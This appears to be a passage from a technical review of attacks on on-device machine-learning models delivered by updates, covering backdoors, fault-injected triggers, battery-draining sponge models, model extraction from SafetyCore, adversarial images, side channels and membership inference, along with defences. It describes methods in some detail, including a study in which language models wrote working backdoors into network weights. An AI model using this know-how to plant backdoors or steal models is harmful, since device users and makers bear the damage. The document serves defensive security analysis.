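*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which most models had at least one weight where flipping a single bit cut accuracy by more than 90%. In a 32-bit weight of 0.01, flipping one particular bit changes the value to about 3 × 10³⁶, which overwhelms everything the model calculates afterwards. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so one flipped bit can move it by at most half its range. This is probably why the small quantised models on sensors tolerate single-bit errors better.

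A model this badly damaged would fail even a brief test with one stored recording. That may not matter to an attacker who only wants to disable a fleet, but one who wants to go unnoticed needs a backdoor.

### How a backdoored model passes its tests

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, write the attacker's goal as a sum to be made as small as possible:

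total loss = Σ loss(F(x), y) + Σ loss(F(x ⊕ t), c)

F is the model, x is a clean input, y is its correct label, x ⊕ t is x with the trigger added, and c is the label the attacker wants. The second sum leaves out inputs whose correct label is already c. Loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired label. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that label.

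Suppose a security camera's model labels photos "person" or "no person", and an attacker wants it to miss anyone who carries a certain sign. With invented numbers, tampering might change the model like this:

| | Original model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability of the correct label, clean photos | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Loss on clean photos | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Typical probability of "no person", people with the sign | 0.01 | 0.98 |
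| Loss on triggered photos | 4.61 | 0.02 |
| Total loss | 4.66 | 0.08 |
| Correct answers on 10,000 clean test photos | 9,600 | 9,590 |
| People missed in 1,000 photos with the sign | 10 | 985 |

The tampered model scores 95.9% on the maker's test instead of 96.0%, a difference that retraining could easily produce by chance. A larger test would not help unless its photos included the sign. If one test photo did show the sign, it would add only one error to about 400 others.

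### Backdoors in phone apps

Li and colleagues added their backdoor without retraining anything. They took the finished model out of an app and attached a second, very small model that looks for the trigger. A neural network has no "if" statement, so they built one from arithmetic:

output = m × (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (original answer)

The value m is 1 when the small model detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. The original model still runs in full, but its answer is discarded when m is 1.

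Thirty volunteers took photos with and without trigger objects. The small detector model found 89.3% of the alert icons on a phone screen, 73.2% of the face masks and 58.1% of the handwritten letters. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's accuracy for the icon, which also counts photos without a trigger. On five well-known image models, the backdoor added less than 2 milliseconds per photo and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

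Li and colleagues then tried the method on 116 Android apps that contained models. In 54 of them, including a payment app with over 100 million downloads, the app ran normally with the altered model. One app for blind users identified a 20-euro note with a handwritten mark as 500 Hungarian forints. Of the other 62 apps, 34 resisted by detecting that they had been repackaged, and the rest mostly used formats that the tool did not support. These results don't show how an attacker would get an altered model onto someone else's phone. Li and colleagues note that some apps download their models while running, which would let an attacker replace the model in transit, but they did not test this route at scale.

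Anyone who inspects the file's structure can see the extra model. Wei and colleagues avoided this by hiding the backdoor in the existing weights. They extracted 89 models from 38,387 Android apps and attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they could establish. For each classifier, they built a trainable copy, collected pictures that matched its labels, and retrained the copy on a mix of clean pictures and pictures containing a trigger. The trigger was a pattern too faint to see, and it was different for every picture.

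The retrained models gave the attacker's label on 96.4% of triggered pictures on average, while their average accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 91.22% to 91.15%. A model for recognising pneumonia lost almost 5 points, but five of the 11 models became more accurate, probably because of the extra training. In those five cases, a maker who chose between versions by accuracy alone would have picked the backdoored one.

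Wei and colleagues also report that DeepPayload cut the accuracy of two large models by more than 35 points, while Li and colleagues measured a drop of 0.9 points on the same models. Wei and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more sensitive to the added parts. But those parts do not change the original calculation, so they can lower accuracy only by raising false alarms. A drop that large would require false alarms on more than half of all clean pictures. A mistake in how the test fed pictures to the detector seems more likely. DeepPayload is therefore probably less destructive than Wei and colleagues suggest, though easier to spot.

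### Backdoors that depend on hardware

An attacker can trigger a backdoor without changing the model's input. Hommes and colleagues planted backdoors in 8-bit image models on a common type of microcontroller and triggered them with a brief electromagnetic pulse near the chip or a dip in its supply voltage. The disturbance changes one byte while the model is calculating, and the model has a hidden response to exactly that value.

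Once the right byte had changed, the models gave the attacker's label in 95.3% to 100% of cases. Electromagnetic pulses changed that byte in only 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the model and the calculation targeted. In one configuration with a 13% success rate, the first success came after a median of six attempts. Voltage dips, tested on a different board, worked 32.2% of the time against the input and almost always against the model's internal values.

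Each attempt affects only one inference, so an attacker has many chances against a door camera that checks every second but only one against a camera that decides from a single photo. The laboratory setup also made the timing easier, because the test board signalled when the targeted calculation began. On a real product, the attacker would have to work that out, for instance from the chip's power use or radio emissions.

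*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. The altered model still answers correctly when the trigger is present, but the trigger makes up to three of its internal values unusually high. Extra circuitry in the chip detects this and changes the final answer. Success rates reached 100% on three standard image collections. Testing the model on a server doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the trigger doesn't change the model's answers without the altered chip. However, the attack needs a dishonest chip designer or factory, so someone who has only broken into an update service couldn't carry it out.

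### Backdoors written by language models

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of a neural network and a written description of the backdoor to insert. The language models could read and change the weights, but they could not run the network, use training examples or compute how each weight affected the loss. Wang and colleagues tested each edited network only after the editing was complete.

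OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced backdoors that worked on 100% of triggered test inputs in all three types of network:

| Network | Trigger | Weights changed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | White square in a corner | 6 of about 235,000 | 94.99%, unchanged |
| Medium-sized image network | White square in a corner | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% to 90.53% |
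| Small language model sorting news articles | The word "flag" at the end | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% to 94.50% |

All five language models succeeded with the digit network and four with the image network, but only Astra succeeded with the news sorter. Some successful edits were clumsy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's backdoor lowered the image network's accuracy by more than 22 points, which any test would reveal. The study shows that such edits are possible, but it lacks complete records of failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often a request succeeds.

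The digit network is the most relevant to edge devices because it is about as small as the models that run on sensors. Six changed weights and their positions take 48 bytes at 32 bits each, less than an Ed25519 signature. A delta update could carry a backdoor that small almost unnoticed if the device did not check who sent it. Researchers could already write backdoors into weights by hand. The language models replaced the expertise this required, but access to the weights is still necessary.

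The experiments assumed quite different kinds of access:

| Study | What the attacker needs | Does the trigger need physical interference with the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The finished model and a way to replace it | No |
| Wei and colleagues | The finished model, suitable pictures and a way to replace the model | No |
| Hommes and colleagues | The model before deployment and an identical chip to practise on | Yes, each time |
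| Amgain and colleagues | The model and the design or manufacture of the chip | No, the altered chip reacts by itself |
| Wang and colleagues | The original weights before release | No |

### Slower answers and drained batteries

A model can also do harm while answering correctly. Many values inside a neural network are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) trained models to produce fewer zeros, which raised the energy and time needed for every input. In their experiments, this almost cancelled the benefit of the specialised chip. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes SkipSponge, a later method that has a similar effect but directly changes the weights of a finished model.

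A tampered model can drain the battery faster on a chip that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Suppose a layer needs a million multiplications and 60% of them involve a zero. The chip performs only 400,000. If a tampered model leaves only 20% zeros, the chip performs 800,000, twice as many. The effect on the battery depends on what else the device does. If inference normally takes 30% of the device's energy and that amount doubles, total use rises by 30%, and a battery that lasted ten months lasts a little under eight. This attack doesn't affect a simple microcontroller that never skips zeros.

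*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) tested sponge poisoning on phone processors and found that newer processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones without them. The size of the effect is unclear because a review of attacks and defences, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), gives the extra battery use in this experiment as 14% to 21% in the text and 25% in a table.

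Delay can matter more than energy use. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so detecting a pedestrian one second late may be too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers can slow object detectors. These detectors first propose many possible objects, then compare the proposals with one another to remove duplicates. With 100 proposals there are at most 4,950 pairs to compare, and with 1,000 there are at most 499,500. A tampered model that proposes hundreds of non-existent objects can therefore cause a large delay, even if they are all discarded later.

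Whether the delay does harm depends on how much time the system has to spare. A camera that analyses ten photos a second has 100 milliseconds for each. If the model normally takes 40 milliseconds, doubling that time causes no problem, but tripling it makes the camera fall behind.

### Flaws in the program that reads the model

Limiting updates to model files protects the rest of the device only if the device reads those files safely, which has not always been the case. ExecuTorch is a program from the PyTorch project that runs models on phones and smaller devices. NVD's *CVE-2025-54949 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how ExecuTorch loaded models. A malicious file could make the program write past the end of the memory reserved for the data, which could let an attacker run their own code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) lists related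 flaws in the same loading process. The developers have corrected all of these flaws.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. A score that high normally means an easy attack from anywhere on the internet, which is true for an app that opens any model it is given. On a device that verifies a signature before reading the model, the attacker would first need to get the file signed, so the practical risk is much lower. The fix is in the model loader, which is part of the firmware or the app, so a maker who updates only model files will leave the flaw in place.

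Some models can do harm even when the software that loads them has no flaws. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, lets a model call built-in functions, and a few of these can read files or use the network. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested four models that abused such functions, including one that sent a private file to an attacker's server and another that set up remote access to the machine. The paper's monitoring tool, which tracks what a model does while it runs, detected all four. On a small device, the simpler remedy is to leave out every function that the maker's models don't need, such as file access on a device that only runs a keyword model.

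### Recorded attacks

None of this work reports a real attack that delivered a malicious model by OTA update. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include 17 papers on attacks against models running on devices. Two of these papers concern tampering and one concerns energy use, and all three describe experiments. But they accepted only papers with a technical contribution and an experimental evaluation, so they would have excluded a plain incident report. Amgain and colleagues also acknowledge that incidents involving chips for neural networks have not been widely observed.

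The closest recorded case still involves the DoFun head units, where attackers used a working update service to install ordinary malware. Anyone who can do that has little need for a backdoored model, since a program that runs any command is more useful for fraud. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants one particular camera or lock to fail without leaving evidence. Victims might mistake such a failure for an ordinary model error, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

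### Catching a tampered model

Signing a model stops most changes made after release. If the device checked the signature each time it loaded the model, signing would prevent the kind of replacement of a finished model that Li and Wei and their colleagues carried out. It does not protect against a backdoor that a supplier or an intruder inserted before the maker signed the model.

#### Searching for triggers

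Before signing a model, its maker can search it for hidden triggers. The Neural Cleanse method calculates, for each label, the smallest change that would make the model give every input that label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the method flags a likely backdoor. In the camera example, it would flag "no person", because a small patch is enough to make the model give every photo that label.

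Hommes and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and three other detectors on their own models. When the trigger was a changed pixel in the input, all four detectors caught the backdoor in the digit model and three caught it in the model for colour pictures. When the trigger was instead a fault that changed a value in the second layer, one detector caught the backdoor in the digit model and none did in the colour model. Detectors that search for suspicious inputs will struggle with such a backdoor because its trigger is never in the input. After Hommes and colleagues adapted one detector by applying the fault during its tests, it found the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all harmless inputs.

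Trigger searches are still useful despite these results. A remote attacker cannot send pulses into a chip but could use input backdoors, and the detectors found most of those. The invisible, changing patterns of Wei and colleagues may be harder to find, but that study measured how closely the altered pictures resembled the originals, not whether detectors caught the backdoor. Trigger searches need test data and many runs of the model, so they belong on the maker's servers rather than on a sensor.

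#### Comparing versions

Comparing a new model with the previous release would not single out the few weights Astra changed, because ordinary retraining changes far more. When Wang and colleagues retrained the news sorter on clean articles, between 69% and more than 99.99% of its weights changed, depending on the method. A backdoor of 119,300 weights would be hidden among hundreds of millions of legitimate changes.

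The comparison works if the maker chooses the right pair of files. The maker can record a hash of the model when training ends and check it again just before converting and signing the model. A match rules out edits in between. If an update should replace only one layer, the maker can also confirm that the other layers are identical. Comparing the models' structures would reveal the extra parts that DeepPayload adds. None of this helps if the training data or process was already compromised.

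#### Testing behaviour before installation

Accuracy tests catch models that are wrong on everything, and they caught the cruder edits in the study by Wang and colleagues. A maker should also measure time and energy per inference, because a model can pass every accuracy test and still drain the battery. These measurements should make sponge poisoning fairly easy to find, since it affects every input and needs no trigger. The maker has to take them on the device itself, because a server that does not skip zeros would show no difference.

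Testing on the finished device could also reveal a backdoor split between the model and the chip, but only if the tester happened to use the trigger.

#### Limits outside the model

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, the maker should also limit the harm a wrong answer can do. A phone can require a PIN for large payments even after its model has recognised the owner's face. A car can compare the speed limit its model reads from a sign with the one on its map. A building can record every entry on a separate system, which will include anyone the camera misses. These safeguards work even if the maker does not know the backdoor's trigger, and they also help with the model's ordinary mistakes.

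The device can limit the model's use of resources in the same way. It can stop an inference that takes too long, deny the model access to files and the network, and cap the number of proposals (possible objects) that an object detector passes to its next step. Gu and colleagues stress that this cap must apply before the device compares the proposals. If the device has already compared 1,000 of them, limiting the final list to 50 objects saves almost no computation.

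A cap on proposals can itself make the car miss people in crowded scenes. A limit of 200 may be enough on a quiet road but too low outside a stadium.

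## How updates expose a model to copying

Someone who wants to tamper with a model usually needs a copy of it first, and a competitor may want one to avoid the cost of training its own. Obtaining a working copy without the owner's permission is called model extraction. Extraction is possible without updates, because anyone who buys a device also gets the model stored on it, but updates make it easier.

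### What an update adds

A thief who wants to copy a model installed at the factory has to extract it from a chip. An update puts the model's weights in a file on a server and sends that file over a network. If the connection is unencrypted, anyone along the route can save a copy. HTTPS prevents this, but it protects the file only until it reaches the device, which the thief may own. Some servers will send the file to anyone who has its address.

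A maker can therefore undo its own precautions if it locks a sensor's memory against reading but offers the same firmware image as an unencrypted download, because a thief can download the image instead.

Each release is also another chance for the maker to make a mistake, such as uploading a file without encrypting it. If this happened in 2% of releases (an invented figure), a maker with monthly releases would have a 38% chance of exposing at least one version within two years (1 − 0.98²⁴). An unencrypted delta update exposes less, because it is of little use without the version it modifies. But a thief who already has version 5 needs only the delta to get version 6.

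The damage is greatest when a whole fleet shares one decryption key. A thief who extracts the key from one device can read every file the maker encrypts with it, including future releases and any old ones the thief has saved. The Philips Hue lamps had this weakness.

### The SafetyCore model

SafetyCore is a service that Google began adding to Android phones in November 2024 without asking their owners. It checks images for nudity on the phone, so that private pictures do not have to go to a server. If its model classifies a picture in Google Messages as explicit, the app blurs it and shows a warning. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, describe how they copied the model from a Pixel 6 and used the copy to fool the app.

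All three work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for on-device models. The company has a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are easy to steal, but the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to check it.

#### Finding and recovering the model

The researchers found the model among the files that SafetyCore had downloaded. It was in the TensorFlow Lite format, so they quickly identified it by the letters "TFL3" near the beginning of the file. It was not encrypted, so they could copy it without running the service.

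The phone's version of the model could produce answers but could not calculate how a change to the picture would affect them. The researchers needed that calculation, so they converted the model to PyTorch, a framework that developers use for training. The file stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which they first had to turn back into ordinary decimals. The standard method of 8-bit storage uses two extra numbers, a scale and a zero point:

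stored value = weight ÷ scale + zero point, rounded to a whole number

weight ≈ scale × (stored value − zero point)

Suppose the scale is 0.02, the zero point is 3 and the original weight is 0.731. The file stores 40, which is 0.731 ÷ 0.02 + 3 = 39.55 rounded to the nearest integer. Anyone with the file can calculate 0.02 × (40 − 3) = 0.74, which is close to the original weight. The phone needs the scale and zero point to run the model, so both have to be available on it.

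The rounding permanently removes a little precision, but the phone's own model has lost it too, so the thief gets something very close to the model the phone runs. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two.

They had no documentation, so they inferred the model's purpose from its structure and outputs. It took a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels and returned four numbers. Some of these numbers were above 0.5 for explicit images, but all were below 0.5 for harmless ones.

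#### Crafting images that the model misjudges

An attacker who has the weights can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the model's score. Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score produces a crafted input, which the model misjudges even though it looks normal to a person.

A much simpler model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the picture's 150,528 colour values by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.002 or −0.002. An attacker who changes each value by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the sum, increases it by 0.01 × 0.002 × 150,528, or about 3. If the sum was −2, the probability of "explicit" rises from 12% to 73%. Knowing the weights helps the attacker a great deal, because random changes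 of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.008. A real network is not a simple sum, so the attacker makes the changes in many small steps and recalculates the best directions after each one.

Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures this way and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and warned that they might be explicit.

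The opposite attack would do more harm, because it would let someone send an explicit picture without triggering the warning. The researchers say the same method works in that direction, but for ethical reasons they did not illustrate it. They conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter for any picture on every Android device, because all the devices share one model.

This conclusion goes further than the published examples. The three pictures were already the size the model expects, and the researchers saved them in a lossless format because JPEG compression would have removed part of the changes. A full-size photograph that the app shrinks before checking would be a harder test. The point about the shared model is stronger, since a picture that fools the attacker's phone should fool any other phone with the same version.

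A larger experiment also suggests that a copied model makes crafted inputs much more effective. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that REOM, the conversion tool used on SafetyCore, converted 92.6% of 244 models in the TensorFlow Lite format. Crafted inputs succeeded 89.03% of the time when the attacker had the converted model, compared with 10.23% for ordinary methods that do not use the model's internals. But in another study they review, attackers using a better method of this kind trained an imitation on an app's answers and succeeded 66.6% of the time across ten apps. Keeping the model file secret therefore makes crafted inputs harder to produce but does not prevent them.

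### How many apps protect their models

The most cited figures come from three studies of Android apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) looked for models in apps from one American and two Chinese stores and tried to extract some of the encrypted models. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, April 2024) presented a tool that runs an app's model without permission. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model theft, tested earlier methods on apps released from 2020 onwards. All of these figures are now dated, and they measure somewhat different things.

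| Study | Published figure | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 41% of apps do not protect their models | 602 of 1,468 apps with models, from a collection of 46,753 |
| Sun and colleagues | 66% of protected apps still give up their models | 18 of 29 apps with encrypted models that the researchers managed to run |
| Ren and colleagues | 82.73% of apps let others reuse their models | 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, as of September 2021 |
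| Nayan and colleagues | 16,500 models from over 200,000 apps | All the models found, encrypted or not |

The 41% depends heavily on one Chinese store, which supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps and had the highest rate of encryption. On Google Play, about 74% of the apps with models did not encrypt them.

The 66% appears to be an arithmetic slip, since 18 out of 29 is 62%. It also leaves out most of the 82 apps that Sun and colleagues tried, which never got as far as using their models, often because they required a local bank account or phone number. The researchers extracted models from 22% of the 82. Still, those 18 successes exposed models used in 347 apps, because app makers often use the same suppliers.

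Nayan and colleagues had less success when they tried the same extraction tool on ten encrypted models. They recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others never started their models. Extraction from memory evidently takes patience and works only on some apps.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that this later study extracted 16,500 models, but according to the original paper, that is the number found. Only 48.81% of those, about 8,000, were unencrypted. Many of the models found were duplicates. Of the roughly 3,000 different models, 33.83%, about 1,000, were unencrypted.

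The 82.73% figure measures reuse rather than copying. DeMistify finds the parts of an app that load and run the model, then calls them with inputs the attacker chooses. The app decrypts its own model and passes its own licence check, so the attacker doesn't have to break the encryption or bypass the check. The attacker gets the model's outputs but not necessarily its weights, and has to keep the app running. With this access, the attacker can still offer the model's service to others or test crafted inputs without limit.

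None of these studies separates models that arrive as updates from models that come with the app. But Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that had the software to run a model but came without one, so these apps had to download a model later. The study does not show how well the apps' developers protected the downloads.

Sun and colleagues also told 12 major companies that their apps had leaked models. Of the five that replied, one had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

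### Encrypting the update

Encrypting the payload prevents anyone without the key from reading the model, whether they intercept it on the network or download the file. Decryption itself takes little time on a phone. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds.

Storing the key safely is harder than encrypting the model. Earlier researchers found keys or licences inside app packages, where a thief could use them to decrypt the model. A device should instead keep its key in hardware that ordinary software can't read.

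Giving each device its own key prevents an attacker from using one extracted key to decrypt the whole fleet's updates. Encrypting a 700 KB model separately for each of a million sensors would produce 700 GB of different files. The maker can instead encrypt the model once with a random key for that release, then encrypt that key separately for each device. At 32 bytes per device, the encrypted keys add only 32 MB.

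This design limits the damage from a theft but does not prevent one. Every device runs the same model, so a thief needs to break into only one of them. The thief can also publish the key for that release, and anyone who has saved the encrypted file can then open it. If the maker finds out which device leaked the key, it can recover by no longer sending that device new keys. With a single fleet-wide key, it would have to replace the key in every device.

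### Why the device's owner can read the model

Encryption protects a model in storage and in transit, but the processor normally needs the unencrypted weights to run it, so the device has to decrypt the model into working memory. Someone who controls the operating system can read that memory or watch the app load the model.

Sun and colleagues captured most of the models they extracted just as the app was about to release the memory holding them. The apps had not erased the decrypted weights after use. Erasing them promptly would give a thief less time to copy them, but the weights would still be in memory while the model was running.

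More layers of encryption do not help either. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again. The researchers still found six decrypted models in its memory, because the app had to remove every layer before it could use the models.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem in principle, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for practical use.

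#### Models compiled into machine code

A maker can also compile the model into machine code, so that there is no separate model file to find. Many small sensors already work this way. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reverses the process, partly by using a language model to recognise what each piece of code calculates. The tool recovered nearly identical models from all 88 compiled programs that used full-precision weights.

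The tool did less well on eight programs with 8-bit weights. The recovered models did similar work to the originals, but their most likely answer was correct only 72% of the time on average. So 8-bit storage can hinder a thief when the weights are part of compiled code, whereas in SafetyCore the thief could read everything needed from the model file. A maker should not rely on this protection lasting, because the test covered only eight programs and such tools are improving.

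### Locked ports and measurements from outside

On a microcontroller, the easiest way to copy a model is often through the debug port, the connector that engineers use to load and test software. Removing the connector offers little protection because a thief with the right equipment can solder on a new one. Huckelberry and colleagues recommend the readout protection built into many chips. On STMicroelectronics chips, the highest level of this protection blocks the debug port from reading flash or working memory but still allows firmware updates. However, it also prevents the maker's engineers from using the port to examine faulty devices that customers return.

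The same chips offer execute-only memory, which the processor can run as instructions but cannot read as data. This suits secret program code better than a model, because the program has to read the weights as data to multiply by them. Readout protection covers only the chip's own memory, so a maker that adds an external flash chip to make room for a second image needs to encrypt the model there.

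#### Recovering weights from power and radio emissions

An attacker can learn about a model's weights without reading any memory, by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. These vary slightly with the numbers the chip handles, for instance with how many of their binary digits are 1. If the chip multiplies an input of 3 by an unknown weight, a weight of 4 gives 12, or 1100 in binary, which has two 1s, while a weight of 5 gives 15, or 1111, which has four. One measurement is too noisy to tell these apart, but the attacker can repeat it with thousands of different inputs and see which of an 8-bit weight's 256 possible values fits best.

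Huckelberry and colleagues describe experiments that used electromagnetic measurements on two common types of microcontroller to recover a network's weights, its number of layers and neurons, and the function each neuron applied. Other researchers recovered weights from power measurements on several microcontrollers. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* (2024) reports attacks on the Jetson Nano, a more powerful board, with success rates of up to 96.7% in a closed-world test and 87.5% in a more realistic open-world test.

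These results come from laboratories. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) reviewed such attacks and found practical limitations, which tests on a modern commercial neural-network chip confirmed. Nayan and colleagues are also sceptical of related attacks that use spying software inside the device. They tried one on models from real apps, and it failed. Most thieves would find it far easier to copy a model from an unencrypted update.

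The key that decrypts updates may be a more attractive target for side-channel measurements than the model. It is only a few bytes long, and if the whole fleet shares it, it also decrypts later releases. The Hue researchers recovered such a key from power measurements.

A maker can disguise the chip's calculations by mixing in random numbers, a method called masking. Huckelberry and colleagues cite research in which the simplest form doubled encryption time, and other work in which masking took more than seven times as many processor cycles and eleven times as much working memory. A battery-powered sensor is unlikely to have that much processing power and memory to spare. Randomly varying the chip's voltage seems to need fewer resources. In one test, it defeated attackers who had 200,000 measurements, but few ordinary microcontrollers can vary their voltage this way.

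### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of the processor, meant to keep the model secret even from someone who controls the operating system. The device decrypts and runs the model inside the TEE. An app sends in a picture and gets back an answer, but never gets access to the weights.

TEEs usually have little memory and run models slowly. They often can't use the phone's graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with models in the study by Sun and colleagues used to speed up their calculations. The smallest Arm microcontrollers lack TrustZone, Arm's version of a TEE. TrustZone also does not encrypt the memory it protects, so a thief with the device could tap the wires between the processor and an external memory chip.

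Some designs put only part of the model in the TEE. TSQP, one of the designs Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, hides the scales of an 8-bit model, which are the factors that convert its stored integers into weights. A thief who copies the rest of the model sees the stored value 40 but can't tell whether it stands for 0.74 or 0.074. Hiding the scales takes very little protected memory because each one serves many weights. But this also means that a thief with suitable test data has far fewer numbers to work out than if the whole model were hidden.

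Another design, ShadowNet, disguises the weights and sends the heaviest calculations to the graphics processor. Nayan and colleagues got it to work on the models from the original paper, but not on models from real apps. Preparing a model took several manual steps, including splitting it and writing the program that runs inside the TEE. A maker that updates its model monthly would have to repeat at least some of this work each time.

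#### Copying a model by asking it questions

Even a perfect trusted execution environment (TEE) has to output the model's answers, so a thief can put thousands of inputs through a device, record the answers and train a new model to give the same ones. Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of copying for small devices in *Enhancing TinyML Security* and found that inputs crafted on a powerful computer could also fool models on a Raspberry Pi and on the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller.

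A cloud service can limit how many queries each customer sends, but the maker of an offline sensor cannot limit its owner's queries. The maker can slow copying by having the sensor return only the final label instead of exact probabilities. This will not stop a patient thief, because researchers have copied models from labels alone. A copy made this way will probably be less exact than a stolen model file, and the thief has to find suitable inputs and pay for training.

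### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone has stolen a model. The owner trains the model to give a chosen label to a secret set of unusual inputs, then tries the same inputs on a suspect product. Suppose a model has ten possible labels and the owner tests 100 secret inputs. An unrelated model would give the chosen label about 10 times by chance, so a product that gives it 80 times almost certainly contains a copy.

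In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a tool that an app store could use to watermark finished models, since many app developers lack the expertise. The tool worked on 327 of 403 real apps (81.14%). They argue that a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect a model better, but few mobile products use one for this, and supporting models from outside developers is complicated.

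This kind of watermark is technically a backdoor, although a harmless one if the chosen answers don't matter. The maker has to tell its testers about it, or they may flag it as an attack. The watermark also changes the weights, so a store that adds it after the maker signs the model would invalidate the signature.

A watermark does not help against a thief who uses the copy only to develop crafted inputs, because there is no suspect product to test. Against a competitor who puts the copy in a product, it helps only if the owner finds the product and can afford to sue.

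### When copying matters less

Some models don't need protection from copying. If a sensor runs an unmodified public keyword model, anyone can already download it. Encrypting the updates would only add overhead, but the maker still has to sign them.

Many makers start from a public model and train it further on their own data. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found that this was common in Android apps. They looked for public models that closely resembled the ones in ten apps and used them to craft inputs that fooled all ten. Keeping such a model secret does little to protect it against crafted inputs, though it can still protect the commercial value of the extra training.

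A model can be worth a lot of money. Sun and colleagues reported in 2020 that one supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. They estimated that developing a model costs about $772,000, but $725,000 of that was a year's pay for five engineers, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed team size.

Frequent updates could also make a stolen copy less useful. Guyomard and colleagues acknowledge that crafted images may stop working when a new version arrives. That helps only if devices install the new version promptly, which few devices in Ebbers's sample had done with their firmware. The new model must also differ enough from the old one. Monthly retraining from the same public model may not change it enough, since inputs crafted on a similar model fooled all ten apps.

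An old copy may be enough for a competitor, since last year's face detector will do for a cheap camera. A thief who wants the newest version can often repeat the same steps after each release. If Google had sent out a new SafetyCore model in the same unencrypted format, the same marker would have identified it. Releasing a new version also doesn't undo anything the stolen one reveals about the people in its training data.

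The argument from quick replacement is weakest for a model that makes security decisions in many products. Sun and colleagues found the same liveness-detection model, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph, in 81 apps. Someone who extracted it from any of those apps could use it to look for ways past the check in all of them. The supplier could not close the gap until every app's maker had released an update and users had installed it.

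## What two versions of a model reveal about its training data

Models are usually more confident about the records they were trained on than about new ones. An attacker can use this difference to work out whether a given record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. Suppose a clinic's patients supplied all the recordings used to train a model that recognises coughs. Anyone who can show that a particular person's cough was among them learns that the person was a patient there.

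Membership inference often does little better than guessing against a single well-trained model. It works much better when the attacker can compare two released versions of the model, known as snapshots.

Over-the-air updates make both snapshots easy to get. A user can copy the old model file before installing the new one, and a device that keeps its old version as a fallback stores both. Devices update at different times, so some phones still run version 5 when others have version 6. If the maker started from a public model, that model serves as the older snapshot, as Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, so the attacker needs only one file from the maker.

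### Why a comparison tells more

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with averages. Suppose a maker of sleep trackers announces that 999 customers sleep 7 hours a night on average. One more customer joins, and the maker updates the average to 6.997 hours. Neither average alone reveals how long the new customer sleeps, but together they show that the total rose from 999 × 7 = 6,993 hours to 1,000 × 6.997 = 6,997 hours, so the new customer sleeps 4 hours.

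A neural network is much more complex than an average, but comparing two versions helps an attacker in a similar way. Suppose a new model gives the correct label a probability of 90% for each of two photos, and the old model gave 88% for the first and 60% for the second. An attacker with only the new model can't tell the photos apart. The old model's scores suggest that the first photo was always easy to classify and that the second was probably in the update's training data.

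### The differential score

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues apply this idea to language models, such as the ones that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. These models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The differential score of a phrase adds up the changes in these probabilities:

score = Σ (new probability − old probability)

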